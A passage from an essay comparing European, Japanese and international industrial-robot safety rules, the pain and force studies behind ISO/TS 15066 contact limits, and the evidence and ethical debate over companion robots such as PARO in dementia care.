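The directive sets broad safety requirements that every machine must meet before it goes on sale. Private standards bodies then write detailed standards for particular hazards and types of machine. A manufacturer that follows a recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that its machine meets the legal requirements covered by that standard. A manufacturer may choose another solution but must then show that the solution meets the law. The manufacturer also compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the machine. For most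 machines, no outside inspector has to approve any of this.

Main writes that following a standard creates a presumption of "acceptable risk", which is broader than the text he quotes. If a standard covers an arm's brakes but not the sharp tool on the end, following it creates no presumption about the tool. Main is more convincing on the weakness of self-certification. He writes that the authorities examine most European-built machines only after the machines have hurt someone.

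Under these rules, Litton would have had to consider what happens when a worker enters the storage system to fix a fault, and record its answer, before delivering the equipment. In Michigan, a jury considered that question after Williams's death.

### How ISO 12100 would deal with a jammed conveyor

ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machines, developed from a 1991 European standard. A designer following it lists everything people will do with a machine, including cleaning it and clearing jams, and identifies the hazards in each task. The designer then estimates the risk and, if it is too high, works through measures in the same order as in the new European machinery regulation before assessing the machine again.

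A factory robot might lift metal castings off a conveyor and load them into a grinder. If misshapen castings jam the conveyor ten times a day, a worker has to step in each time and pull one out.

1. **Design the hazard out.** The designer adds a chute that drops misshapen castings outside the robot's reach, so that workers rarely need to enter. Mechanical stops limit the arm's swing and leave room for a body between the arm and the conveyor.
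2. **Guard against what remains.** A fence surrounds the robot, and opening its gate cuts the power to the arm. The robot restarts only when somebody closes the gate and presses a button outside, from a spot with a view of the whole area.
3. **Warn people about the rest.** The manual explains how to lock off the power, a sign on the gate repeats it, and the manufacturer tells the employer what training workers need.

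A calculation with invented numbers shows why the order matters. If a robot jams ten times a day, workers will enter its cell 2,500 times over 250 working days. If they forget to lock off the power once in a thousand entries, someone will stand next to a live robot two or three times a year. Adding a gate switch that fails once in a thousand openings reduces this to once in 400 years, provided that workers still lock off the power as reliably as before. If they come to trust the switch and stop locking off the power, the figure returns to two or three times a year. With the chute, workers don't enter the cell, so their safety doesn't depend on remembering to lock off the power.

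OSHA's manual recommends the same order, with design changes and guards before procedures and signs. Main supports the general idea but finds the standard vague. For example, the standard tells designers to take ease of access for maintenance "into account", and he asks how anyone could prove that a designer had not done so.

A fence can't protect workers who have to be inside it, as they often do when teaching a robot. OSHA's manual describes an engineering solution in which the robot moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second and stops unless the worker holds a switch in its middle position. Japan's 1983 ordinance had also required a way to stop the robot, but it relied more on written procedures.

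### How Japan turned towards safety by design

Mikami and Kabe credit the 2003 edition of ISO 12100 with changing how Japanese safety specialists thought. The change had begun by June 2001, when, according to Fujimori, the labour ministry issued its first general guidelines on machine safety. In 2005 Japan added risk assessment to its workplace safety law, and in 2007 the ministry rewrote the guidelines to fit. In its notes on the 2007 guidelines, the ministry explains that the law's phrase, roughly "danger or harmfulness", refers to what ISO calls a hazard.

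Under the new guidelines, the manufacturer should first assess the risks, improve the design, add guards and tell the customer which risks remain. The employer should then repeat the process and use training and protective equipment for whatever risks are left. Training, which had been central to the old system, now came last. But the guidelines only advised manufacturers, and Mikami and Kabe wanted Japan to impose a binding duty like the one in the directive.

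The old ordinance also stayed in force alongside the new guidelines. In *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis and Questionnaire*, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that most robot accidents still happened when people went in for maintenance or inspection, as Urada had done. They also found that the ordinance and Japan's industrial standards required different protective measures. They recommended aligning the two and requiring manufacturers or installers to tell users about the remaining risks.

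The best-known conflict was over fences. A ministry notice of 1983 had exempted robots whose motors were rated at 80 watts or less. *産業用ロボット関連法規* (2018), the Japan Robot Association's summary of robot laws, explains that if a robot had several motors, the most powerful one counted. Power is an imperfect measure of danger, because a geared-down motor can push hard at low speed. Ignoring friction, an 80-watt motor moving a robot arm at a tenth of a metre a second can push with a force of 800 newtons, about the weight of an 80-kilogram person.

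The rule for robots above 80 watts applied only where contact could endanger a worker, and official guidance from 1983 accepted light beams, pressure mats, ropes with warning signs, or a person standing guard as alternatives to a fence. But the rule didn't make clear when a person and a powerful robot could share a workspace, so a cautious employer would have put up a fence. Kawasaki Robotics' *Kawasaki Robot e-News* (2013) described the rule more strictly, telling customers that any robot above 80 watts had to stand behind a fence.

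The newsletter, which came from Akashi, the city where Urada had died, welcomed a government panel's proposal to relax the rule and presented the reform as a way to make factories more efficient. Robot makers wanted to sell collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people and have no fence around them.

The ministry changed its guidance in December 2013 but not the ordinance itself. Its leaflet on the change describes two ways employers can use a robot without a fence. They can carry out a risk assessment, conclude that contact with the robot poses no danger, and keep a record. Or they can use a robot that its designer, manufacturer and installer have declared to meet ISO's standard for industrial robots, with a technical file as evidence.

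In an accompanying note to its regional offices, the ministry also gave examples of what would count as safe (厚生労働省, 2013). A trapping hazard is acceptable if at least 500 millimetres separate the arm from nearby structures, or if people can free a trapped worker by hand without using the robot's power. At the time, ISO was still discussing how much force was harmless. The required technical file closely resembles the one in the European directive, including a declaration for partly completed machinery. Japan still did not bind manufacturers as Europe did, but their customers now had a reason to ask for European-style documents.

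Some Japanese specialists want to go further. In conference proceedings from INRS (2018), France's institute for safety at work, the safety researcher Mukaidono divides the history into three stages. "Safety 0.0" depends on human attention, "Safety 1.0" separates people from machines, and "Safety 2.0", or collaborative safety, links people, machines and their surroundings through shared information. The robot with the jammed conveyor might, for instance, recognise a trained worker's electronic tag, slow down as she approaches and stop before she reaches the castings, though it would also have to stop if the tag's battery ran out.

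Mukaidono promotes this idea but doesn't test it. The idea also existed before it had its current name. In 1982, Kawaguchi and colleagues objected to placing the whole burden on people and wanted robots that would detect someone approaching and respond safely.

### Law, trade or culture?

Law best explains who had to act after each death. Williams's widow could not sue Ford, so the case focused on Litton's design. Japan's ministry regulated employers through an ordinance, which led to fences, procedures and training. The 2013 relaxation of Japan's rules also supports the legal explanation. It let employers put powerful robots next to people within months of the panel's proposal, and Japanese attitudes to machines are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

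Trade partly explains why Japan chose the European method. A 1995 World Trade Organization agreement requires members to base technical rules on international standards where these exist, and ISO 12100 had European origins. Japanese firms that exported to Europe had to meet the directive anyway, and Main observes that global companies refuse to maintain separate product lines for separate standards. Direct foreign pressure over factory safety seems to have been weaker. Mikami and Kabe report that Japan's trade ombudsman received 671 complaints between 1989 and 1996, of which 11 concerned the workplace safety law and 127 concerned food.

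The best evidence for a cultural explanation is that Japanese specialists still place confidence in skilled workers. In *Discussion of the social system and regulations related to safety of machinery*, Umezaki, Fukuda and colleagues (2014) propose combining European principles with Japan's "onsite capabilities", the skill of its workers, managers and production engineers. Mikami, a co-author, had criticised safety by care seven years earlier. This preference persisted after ISO 12100 was introduced, as a cultural habit might. But the law still put the binding duties on employers, so the old incentive to rely on workers also remained.

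Relying on workers' care for safety is not especially Japanese either. The quality-control movement, in which Japanese workers meet to improve their own workplace, began with methods that the American W. E. Deming introduced in 1950. In the Michigan case, the American manufacturer Litton had also relied on workers to be careful and follow the rules. It argued that Ford should have trained Williams and kept him out while the machinery was live, but a jury held Litton liable for the design.

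## How much force may a robot apply to a person?

When Japan's labour ministry let employers remove the fences around powerful robots in 2013, ISO had not yet settled how hard such a robot could safely push a person. A robot arm that shares a bench with a worker will eventually touch them, so its designers need a force limit for each part of the body. Japanese researchers started measuring these limits in the 1990s. German researchers later supplied many of the limits used today, and ISO published them in a form that engineers can convert into a maximum speed.

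### How much pain people will bear

Engineers at the labour ministry's safety research institute expected robots to work outside safety fences, helping elderly and disabled people. Car-crash research was little use for setting force limits for these robots, because crash researchers set their limits at moderate injury. In *Evaluation of Human Pain Tolerance for Human-Oriented Robot Design*, Ikeda and Sugimoto (1998) set the limit at pain instead, because people feel pain before they are injured.

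Researchers used a compressed-air cylinder to press a brass disc, ten millimetres across, against 12 points on the body. The 16 volunteers were men and women from their teens to their fifties. They wore work clothes, looked away from the disc and hit a switch when they could bear no more. On average they stopped the machine at 65 to 146 newtons (N), depending on the point. The most sensitive volunteers stopped it at 13 to 46 N.

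In the impact tests, the machine struck 13 men at three points, once a second and harder each time. It approached at 0.35 metres a second, which Ikeda and Sugimoto thought slow enough not to frighten anybody. They used a swinging hammer for the briefest blows. The men tolerated more force when a blow was brief.

Ikeda and Sugimoto had picked pain partly because they believed its threshold varied little from person to person, but their own data fit this belief poorly. At every point, the least sensitive volunteer withstood almost three times as much force as the most sensitive one, or more.

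A later study from the same institute tried to protect sensitive people. Ikeda and Saito (2005), in *Proposal of Inherently Safe Design Method and Safe Design Indexes*, tested nine healthy men at 13 points and estimated the force that only one man in twenty would find unbearable. The lowest result, 57.7 N on the upper arm, became their proposed limit for contact anywhere on the body. (Nine men are too few to locate the most sensitive twentieth with any precision.)

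They recognized that a motor held to their limit of 57.7 N could hardly move the robot's arm, unless the robot was very small, and certainly couldn't support a patient. So they kept the strong motor and tried to limit how much of its force would reach a person. One of their devices was a joint, filled with a magnetic fluid, that slips once the load passes a set level.

Ikeda and Saito wrote that a designer can't count on people to dodge, and researchers at the Japanese labour ministry's institute were already working on safety by design in the 1990s. So it is too simple to say that Japan relied on careful workers until international standards arrived.

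### Crash tests with a robot arm

Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied injury instead of pain. In 2007 they tested DLR's own lightweight arm, which weighed about 14 kilograms, at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German motoring club. The arm hit a car-industry dummy at up to two metres a second. From the dummy's sensors they calculated the Head Injury Criterion, a score that combines how sharply a head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts.

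The scores stayed far below the level that car engineers associate with serious injury. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that even a very heavy robot would not reach a dangerous score at that speed, provided the head was free to move. A free head moves away when struck, so once the robot is much heavier than the head, extra weight adds little to the impact.

The result does not rule out serious injury. A robot can break a cheekbone without producing a high score, and a heavy robot can crush a head that is against a wall. The score was designed for car crashes and is too coarse for preventing every injury in a factory. In the team's later tests on pig tissue, a robot holding a knife could cut deeply even at modest speeds. DLR was also testing its own product, although it published the unfavourable findings too.

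### The Mainz pain study

The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), which insures people against workplace accidents, needed finer limits. Its research institute had compiled provisional limits from published injury data, but a literature review found no systematic measurements of pain across the body. DGUV therefore funded a study at Mainz University's medical centre. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports the study in detail.

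They tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body, three times each. Supports held the person still while a square plunger with rounded edges, about 1.4 centimetres wide, pressed 5 N harder every second, or more slowly at the temple, jaw and neck. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure first became painful, much earlier than the point the Japanese researchers had recorded. Because edges and corners concentrate force, a film on the plunger measured how the pressure varied across its surface.

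Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the jaw muscle, the median volunteer felt pain at 15 N, but a tenth felt it by 9 N and another tenth only above 26 N. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 N, with a tenth feeling pain by 35 N and another tenth only above 102 N. Women had lower thresholds than men, and metalworkers tended to have higher thresholds than others. Age made little difference. After 12,047 measurements, Muttray and colleagues had counted 16 small bruises on ten people, none of them from the first round. They concluded that the onset of pain is a safe limit for squeezing healthy people.

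ISO used the results in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. According to the notes to the limits in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), the pressure limits are set at the third quartile of the Mainz results, which means three-quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain by the time the plunger reached that pressure.

The force limits came instead from 180 publications on injury, which DGUV's institute used to set limits below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. This is why the limit for the hand is 140 N, although nine out of ten people in Mainz felt pain in a fingertip by 102 N. Both figures can be reasonable, since a broad, padded surface spreads the force and hurts less than a small plunger. But *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* summarizes ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding contact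 beyond the onset of pain, which is hard to accept when most people would find some permitted contacts painful.

ISO/TS 15066 also allows twice as much force and pressure when contact lasts less than half a second, except on the head. DGUV attributes this doubling to two publications, including a 1997 article by Yamada, Ikeda, Sugimoto and others. Ikeda and Sugimoto's 1998 report is an expanded version of that article. The German limits for brief contact are therefore based partly on data from the Japanese volunteers.

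### From a force limit to a speed limit

Once a collision has started, a robot has only hundredths of a second to react, so it is easier to limit its speed beforehand. The calculation treats the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the skin and flesh. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the steps for a robot of mass m_R that moves at speed v and hits a body part of mass m_H at rest:

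1. The two masses keep their total momentum. When the flesh is most compressed, they move together at m_R × v / (m_R + m_H).
2. At that moment they have less energy of motion than the robot had before. The difference is ½ × mu × v², where mu = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. That energy is now in the compressed flesh. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F² / (2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal gives v = F / sqrt(mu × k), which is the highest safe speed if F is the force limit.

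Suppose the moving parts of an arm weigh 26 kilograms and it carries a two-kilogram load. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the moving parts plus the load, which makes 15 kilograms. The chest has a force limit of 140 N, or 280 N for a brief knock, a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre (25,000 N per metre) and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The reduced mass, mu, is then 15 × 40 / (15 + 40), or 10.9 kilograms, and the speed limit for a brief knock is 280 / sqrt(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres a second.

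The table applies the same formula to other parts of the body. It uses the specification's values as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

| Body part | Force limit for a brief knock (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit for a 15 kg robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
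| Lower leg | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Upper arm | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Hand | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

The robot may hit the hand more than twice as fast as the chest, even though both have the same force limit and the chest is softer. This is because the hand is light and the robot knocks it aside, much as the free head moved away in the DLR tests. A hand lying on a table can't move away, so the formula has to use the robot's full 15 kilograms for mu, and the speed limit drops from 1.35 to 0.26 metres a second.

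Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, so that it could be allowed to move faster. If the controller made 15 kilograms behave like five, the speed limit for contact with the chest would rise from 0.54 to 0.84 metres a second. But the worker would depend on the controller working at the moment of impact, whereas an arm that really weighs less hits more gently even when its software fails.

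### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. Somebody who walks into a stationary arm at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second therefore exceeds the limit for the chest, and the robot cannot prevent it.

The shape of the tool matters as much as the speed. A force of 280 N through a screwdriver tip of half a square centimetre produces a pressure of 560 N per square centimetre, even if it spreads evenly, while the limit for a brief knock on the back of the hand is about 400 N per square centimetre. At an American safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a weak robot that handles a knife is acceptable, as reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. OSHA warns its inspectors that robots able to carry only three kilograms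 can do very dangerous jobs.

Because of such details, DGUV expects a robot's installer to measure the force and pressure of contact. The installer lets the robot hit or squeeze a measuring device with a spring as stiff as the relevant body part, then compares the peak readings with the limits. DGUV also calls for inspections, normally once a year, because brakes wear out and customers change tools and programs.

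How an installer measures force can change how fast a robot is allowed to move. DGUV's 2017 instructions require the measuring device to be fixed in place, even for collisions in which the person's hand would be free to move, so that the results are repeatable. A fixed device can't recoil as a hand would, so the robot that may hit a free hand at 1.35 metres a second would, by the formula, have to slow to 0.26 metres a second to pass this test. DGUV's institute has since built a device that behaves more like a human body.

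### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, dates from 1992. Its 2025 edition added the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 to the part on robot systems. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO did not change the limits, so the speeds in the table still apply.

ISO did change its vocabulary. It no longer calls a robot collaborative and uses the word only for an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. This answers Nelson Shea's question about the knife, because a buyer might otherwise assume that an arm sold as collaborative is safe whatever it holds.

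According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the new edition also includes a simpler option for slow robots, which treats any contact as safe while the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres a second. But at that speed, a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms would hit a face with about 126 N, nearly twice the limit in the table. DGUV's answer is to arrange the workplace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head, which is practical at a workbench but less so beside a bed.

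A robot that always moves slowly enough to touch people safely wastes time when nobody is near. The standard therefore allows another method, in which sensors track the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops as that distance shrinks. Some researchers have robots switch between the two methods, so that they work fast until someone comes near and then move gently enough for safe contact.

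### What ISO 13482 adds for personal care robots

ISO/TS 15066 does not apply outside industry, although its principles may be useful there (CSA Group, *ISO/TS 15066:2016*, 2016). ISO 13482 covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants such as powered leg braces, and carriers that transport people. Jacobs's *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots* describes the draft of ISO 13482 from the viewpoint of Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute.

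The draft lists typical hazards for each kind of robot and specifies how reliable each safety function must be. Engineers grade this reliability from a to e. A function at level d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, and one at level e at most once in ten million. The automatic protective stop needs only level c on a small, slow platform for one standing passenger, but it needs level e on a larger or faster carrier, which could injure its passengers and the people around it more seriously.

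Factory force limits would be of little help in designing a robot that lifts people. Lifting a person of 60 kilograms takes nearly 600 N. If one arm goes under the back and the other under the thighs, each carries about 300 N, while ISO/TS 15066 allows a sustained force of 210 N on the back and 220 N on the thighs. Those limits are for accidental contact, whereas a robot that lifts people has to hold them. Its designer has to consider instead how widely the arms spread the load and how long they press on the same skin.

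A robot can also be designed to avoid contact. Fraunhofer's household robot Care-O-bot 3 offered people objects on a tray and kept its arm folded behind its back while they took them. This works for handing over a glass of water, but a robot can't get somebody out of bed without touching them.

Gurvinder Virk of Britain chaired the group that wrote ISO 13482, and Jeff Fryman of the United States chaired the group responsible for ISO 10218. South Koreans led two related groups, on vocabulary and on service robots. Experts came from China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and each country's standards body could comment on every draft. Japan had the most ambitious plans for care robots but led none of these groups.

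### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Most of these rules assume that a robot without power is safe. An ordinary factory arm has brakes that lock its joints when the current stops, but a humanoid that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power.

The fall would exceed every limit in the table. By the formula above, the chest may absorb about 1.6 joules in a brief knock. Even a humanoid as light as ASIMO would release about 250 joules in toppling, and one per cent of that going into somebody's chest would exceed the limit.

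ISO 13482 had already addressed the problem in vehicles like the Segway, which also stay upright only while their motors run. Its draft required more reliable balance control for such machines, level e instead of d for the larger ones. The difference matters when there are many robots. Ten thousand humanoids that each work 2,000 hours a year accumulate 20 million hours. At the highest failure rate each level allows, their balance control would fail dangerously 20 times a year at level d and twice a year at level e.

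In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. The American companies Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics took part. The main difficulty is deciding what an emergency stop should do. The robot could kneel or sit down before cutting its power, but it would still be moving in the meantime and might be crushing the person who pressed the button. Until engineers agree on a better answer, keeping people away from the robot is the most dependable protection. Agility's humanoid Digit, for instance, has worked in warehouse areas that people stayed out of while it was running.

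The draft covers only industrial workplaces. Keeping people away from the robot would not work in a home, because a humanoid helping an elderly woman to stand up would have to be close enough to fall on her.

### Are these national numbers?

The researchers' employers explain their criteria for harm better than their nationality does. Japanese researchers asked how much pain people would bear, the Mainz team asked when pain begins, and DLR asked when a head suffers serious injury. Mainz and DLR are both in Germany, but their criteria differ more than those of Mainz and the Japanese institute. The two teams that chose pain worked for or were paid by bodies responsible for preventing accidents at work, while DLR built robots and borrowed its test from the car industry.

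The share of people a limit is meant to protect can also outweigh the choice of pain criterion. Ikeda and Saito used unbearable pain, which permits more force than the onset of pain, the criterion in ISO/TS 15066. But they protected all but the most sensitive 5% of men, while the ISO/TS 15066 committee accepted a pressure that hurts three people in four. Ikeda and Saito's limit of 57.7 N is well under half the 150 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the upper arm, though they used a small, round probe and the ISO figure is meant for broader surfaces.

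The traditions have largely converged on one set of figures. German insurers paid for a table that includes a factor from Japanese experiments, and an American chaired the group responsible for the standard. The American R15.06 has been a national version of ISO 10218 since 2012. Trade is a likely reason for the convergence, as it was with ISO 12100. Meeting the standard still has different legal consequences in Europe, where a maker gains a presumption of conformity, and in the United States, where it may still have to persuade a jury.

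The figures rest on an assumption about bodies, because the 100 people tested in Mainz were not representative, although DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) calls them that. Sixty were students, university staff and their acquaintances, half were under 32, and nobody was over 66. Muttray and colleagues excluded pregnant women and people with diabetes, brittle bones or blood-thinning medicine, and some candidates stayed away because they were afraid of pain. The researchers did not test women's breasts, which they considered too sensitive, or feet, because factory workers wear safety shoes.

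Most of these exclusions were sensible for an experiment that hurts people, and the resulting group resembles a metal factory's workforce fairly well. Muttray and colleagues warned that their results don't readily apply to sick people. But a single table covers both men and women, although the women felt pain earlier. The same table is used for factories in Osaka and Ohio, even though all the volunteers came from one part of Germany. Possible differences in pain thresholds between nations are less worrying than the differences the study found within one group of healthy Germans.

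Fraunhofer IFF, another German institute, has collected better data. In tests from 2015 to 2019, researchers hit and squeezed more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device (Fraunhofer IFF, 2021). The institute used the results to calculate limits for brief and sustained contact at all 29 points, which could replace the borrowed factor of two. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the standards committees have received the findings, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept the old limits.

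## When does a companion robot become a safety problem?

PARO, a robot seal, weighs 2.55 kilograms and cannot crawl, so the force limits for collaborative robots are hardly relevant to it. People worry instead that its users grow fond of it. Makers build companion robots mainly for social or emotional contact, so they treat attachment as a benefit to design for. Some philosophers regard it as the result of deception. Psychologists, and recently lawmakers, ask whether it becomes dependence. A user may feel better, hold a false belief about the robot and see less of her friends, all at the same time.

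### How PARO and AIBO encourage attachment

PARO is 57 centimetres long and weighs about as much as a newborn baby, so people tend to hold it like one. It reacts to touch, speech and light by moving its head, blinking and playing recordings of harp seal cries, according to the Taipei Times (2018). *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, describes a simple model of emotions that makes PARO act happy, angry or sleepy. PARO also learns the name its users give it, and its gestures become more affectionate with use. Shibata, its designer, chose a seal partly because few people have handled one. Users of his earlier robot cat had compared it with real cats and found it disappointing.

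AIBO, which Sony sold from 1999, required more work from its owner. A pat on the head made the robot dog more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a sharp tap made it less likely. The software developed the dog from puppy to adult over weeks, so owners could feel they had raised it. Its simulated moods sometimes made it ignore a command, which owners could take as a sign that it had a will of its own.

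This kind of attachment makes the owner dependent on the manufacturer. Sony stopped making AIBO robot dogs in 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014. Some owners then held Buddhist funerals for robot dogs whose parts would be used to repair others.

American and European researchers designed robots to encourage attachment too. Kismet, a robot head Breazeal built at MIT, had simulated needs for company, toys and rest. It looked sad when nobody was near and drew back when someone came too close, and people adjusted their behaviour to suit it. Breazeal wanted adults to treat Kismet like an infant because she hoped it would learn from them as infants do.

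In Europe, a consortium led from Pisa proposed "Robot Companions for Citizens", a family of soft-bodied helpers that it presented as an expression of European values. The proposal competed for about €1 billion in research funding over ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission chose projects on graphene and the human brain instead.

### Trials of PARO in dementia care

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial of PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. Nine homes received PARO, ten received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and nine continued their usual care. Residents with a seal spent 15 minutes alone with it on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Researchers filmed them and measured how long they looked at the seal, talked or seemed agitated.

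The table gives effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups divided by the spread of their scores. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

| After ten weeks | PARO compared with the switched-off seal | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | not applicable |
| Talking while engaged with the seal | 0.29 | not applicable |
| Pleasure | no significant difference | 0.20 |
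| Less agitation on film | no significant difference | 0.12 |
| Less agitation as rated by staff | no significant difference | no significant difference |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.61 means about 73% of people with the switched-off seal looked at it less than the average PARO user did. An effect of 0.12 on agitation means only about 55% of people in usual care were more agitated than the average PARO user. The staff ratings covered the previous two weeks, while the films covered half an hour around a session, so any calming effect may have ended soon after someone took the seal away, or been too small for staff to notice.

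Each coder worked on films of only one group, so a strict coder could have created a false difference between groups. Tests showed very high agreement between coders, which makes this less likely. More importantly, residents' mood improved about as much with a soft toy as with a robot that costs several thousand dollars.

PARO's supporters can point to newer evidence from Japan. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, noted that nobody had yet run a randomised trial of PARO there. They compared one hour-long session a week with three in six group homes for people with dementia. Staff put the robotic seal on a table in the common room, announced it and mostly left residents to interact with it on their own.

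After a month, the burden that residents' symptoms placed on carers, scored from 0 to 60, had fallen from 5.8 to 3.0 with three sessions a week and risen from 9.3 to 9.8 with one. The difference between these changes was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). The symptoms themselves showed no significant difference.

This is weak evidence. The groups differed widely at the start, the pandemic ended the trial early with 85 participants, and no group went without PARO. The chief care workers who filled in the questionnaires almost certainly noticed how often the seal appeared. Shibata was also one of the researchers.

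*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials of social robots with 2,476 adults and children in 17 countries, and could combine results from 20 of them. Of seven outcomes, including depression, agitation and quality of life, only psychiatric and behavioural symptoms improved significantly, by 0.44. This result was no longer significant in five of the six reanalyses that each left out one trial.

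Kim and Jeon also estimated that the effect on the same symptoms in a new care home could range from −0.42, a moderate worsening, to 1.30, a very large improvement. People can enjoy 15 minutes with PARO, but nobody has shown that it reliably treats dementia. Kim and Jeon concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use and that robots should add to human care.

### James Wright's fieldwork in a Japanese care home

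A robot that helps residents in a trial may still make a care home worse if it takes up too much of the staff's time. The anthropologist James Wright spent three months with engineers on Japan's government-funded care-robot project, then seven months in a care home that tried three robots: a lifting machine called Hug, SoftBank's talking humanoid Pepper, and PARO. The care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than any other robot, although Wright says in Danely's interview *Relatives and Robots* that more than 80% of them reported back pain.

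One reason was moral. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one thought that Hug moved people "like a piece of luggage". Another reason was the work the robots created. Staff had to move, clean, start, update, explain, watch over and store them, which took time they could have spent talking with residents. Wright concludes in *Robots vs migrants?* that the machines gave carers more tasks, removed skill from parts of the job and raised the home's costs.

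PARO created a different kind of work for carers, who had to supervise its use even though it was meant to occupy residents without supervision. In a 2023 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Wright describes a resident who kept trying to pull off its fur and another who became so attached that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Her attachment was a safety problem because a frail person who won't eat can soon become ill.

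The home Wright studied can't represent all of Japan. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) reports studies in which robots helped reduce staff turnover in Japanese long-term care. Workers in the home Wright studied weren't hostile to technology either. They used tablets for their records, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

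A shortage of carers explains why the Japanese government paid for these robots, but that doesn't mean the robots reduced the shortage. Japanese culture also didn't make the staff in the fieldwork welcome them.

### Is an affectionate robot a deception?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case against robot pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), an article prompted by AIBO. He and Linda Sparrow extended it to care for old people in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). The argument has four premises:

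1. A robot pet does not care about its owner, because it has no feelings.
2. The owner gains much from its company only if she believes, at some level, that it does care.
3. The designers intend her to form this belief.
4. How well a person's life goes depends partly on what is true, and not only on how it feels to her.

If all four hold, the comfort is worth less than it seems, and the designers wrong the owner by setting out to mislead her.

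Defenders of robot pets usually dispute the second premise, since many owners know that they have bought a machine. In *Hardware Companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed online forums for AIBO owners and found that 75% of participants wrote about AIBO as technology and 60% wrote as if it had mental states, which means at least a third must have done both. Only 12% wrote as if it had moral standing, for example a right to respect.

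The Australian trial is another reason for doubt, because a switched-off seal, which cannot respond to anyone, did about as much for mood as a working one. Much of the comfort may come from holding something soft and heavy, which requires no belief that the robot cares. But some residents with dementia may have thought the switched-off seal was alive too, and the trial can't show what they believed.

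The comparison with fiction challenges the third premise. A reader who cries over a novel has not been defrauded, because she knows the story is invented. An adult who buys a robot seal labelled as a robot and enjoys pretending it is alive is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker in a dementia ward, where the family and staff know the seal is a robot but the resident may not.

Knowing how a robot works also doesn't always change how people respond to it. Around 2001, Breazeal, the sociologist Sherry Turkle and colleagues introduced 60 children to Kismet and to Cog, the MIT humanoid torso. After the researchers showed the children how Cog worked, many of them still treated it as a creature with feelings.

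The British researchers Amanda and Noel Sharkey answer the fiction argument in *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021) by arguing that a robot's appearance can deceive someone even if nobody meant it to, and that such deception is wrong when it does harm. On this view, a robot seal that cheers up a confused man for fifteen minutes is acceptable, but a robot whose friendly face persuades his family that he no longer needs visitors is not. This test is more useful to a care home than the Sparrows' argument, because staff can observe missed visits more easily than beliefs.

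### Neglect, and what the robot replaces

The Sparrows' other objection would apply even if every user understood the machine. Care homes face pressure to cut costs, so managers who buy robots will be tempted to employ fewer people. Some residents have much of their day's conversation with the person who cleans their room. A cleaning robot could therefore increase isolation even if nobody became attached to it.

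In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), the Sharkeys list reduced human contact as their first concern about care robots, followed by objectification and the loss of privacy and liberty. They don't reject care robots altogether. A robot that helps a woman leave the house, for example, might increase her contact with people. In *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010), they worry more about young children, because a child who spends most of the day with a robot may miss the human responses needed for normal attachment.

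Supporters of companion robots reply that the alternative may be loneliness. If a widow has no visitors, PARO isn't replacing human company, and taking the robotic seal away in the name of human dignity may leave her worse off.

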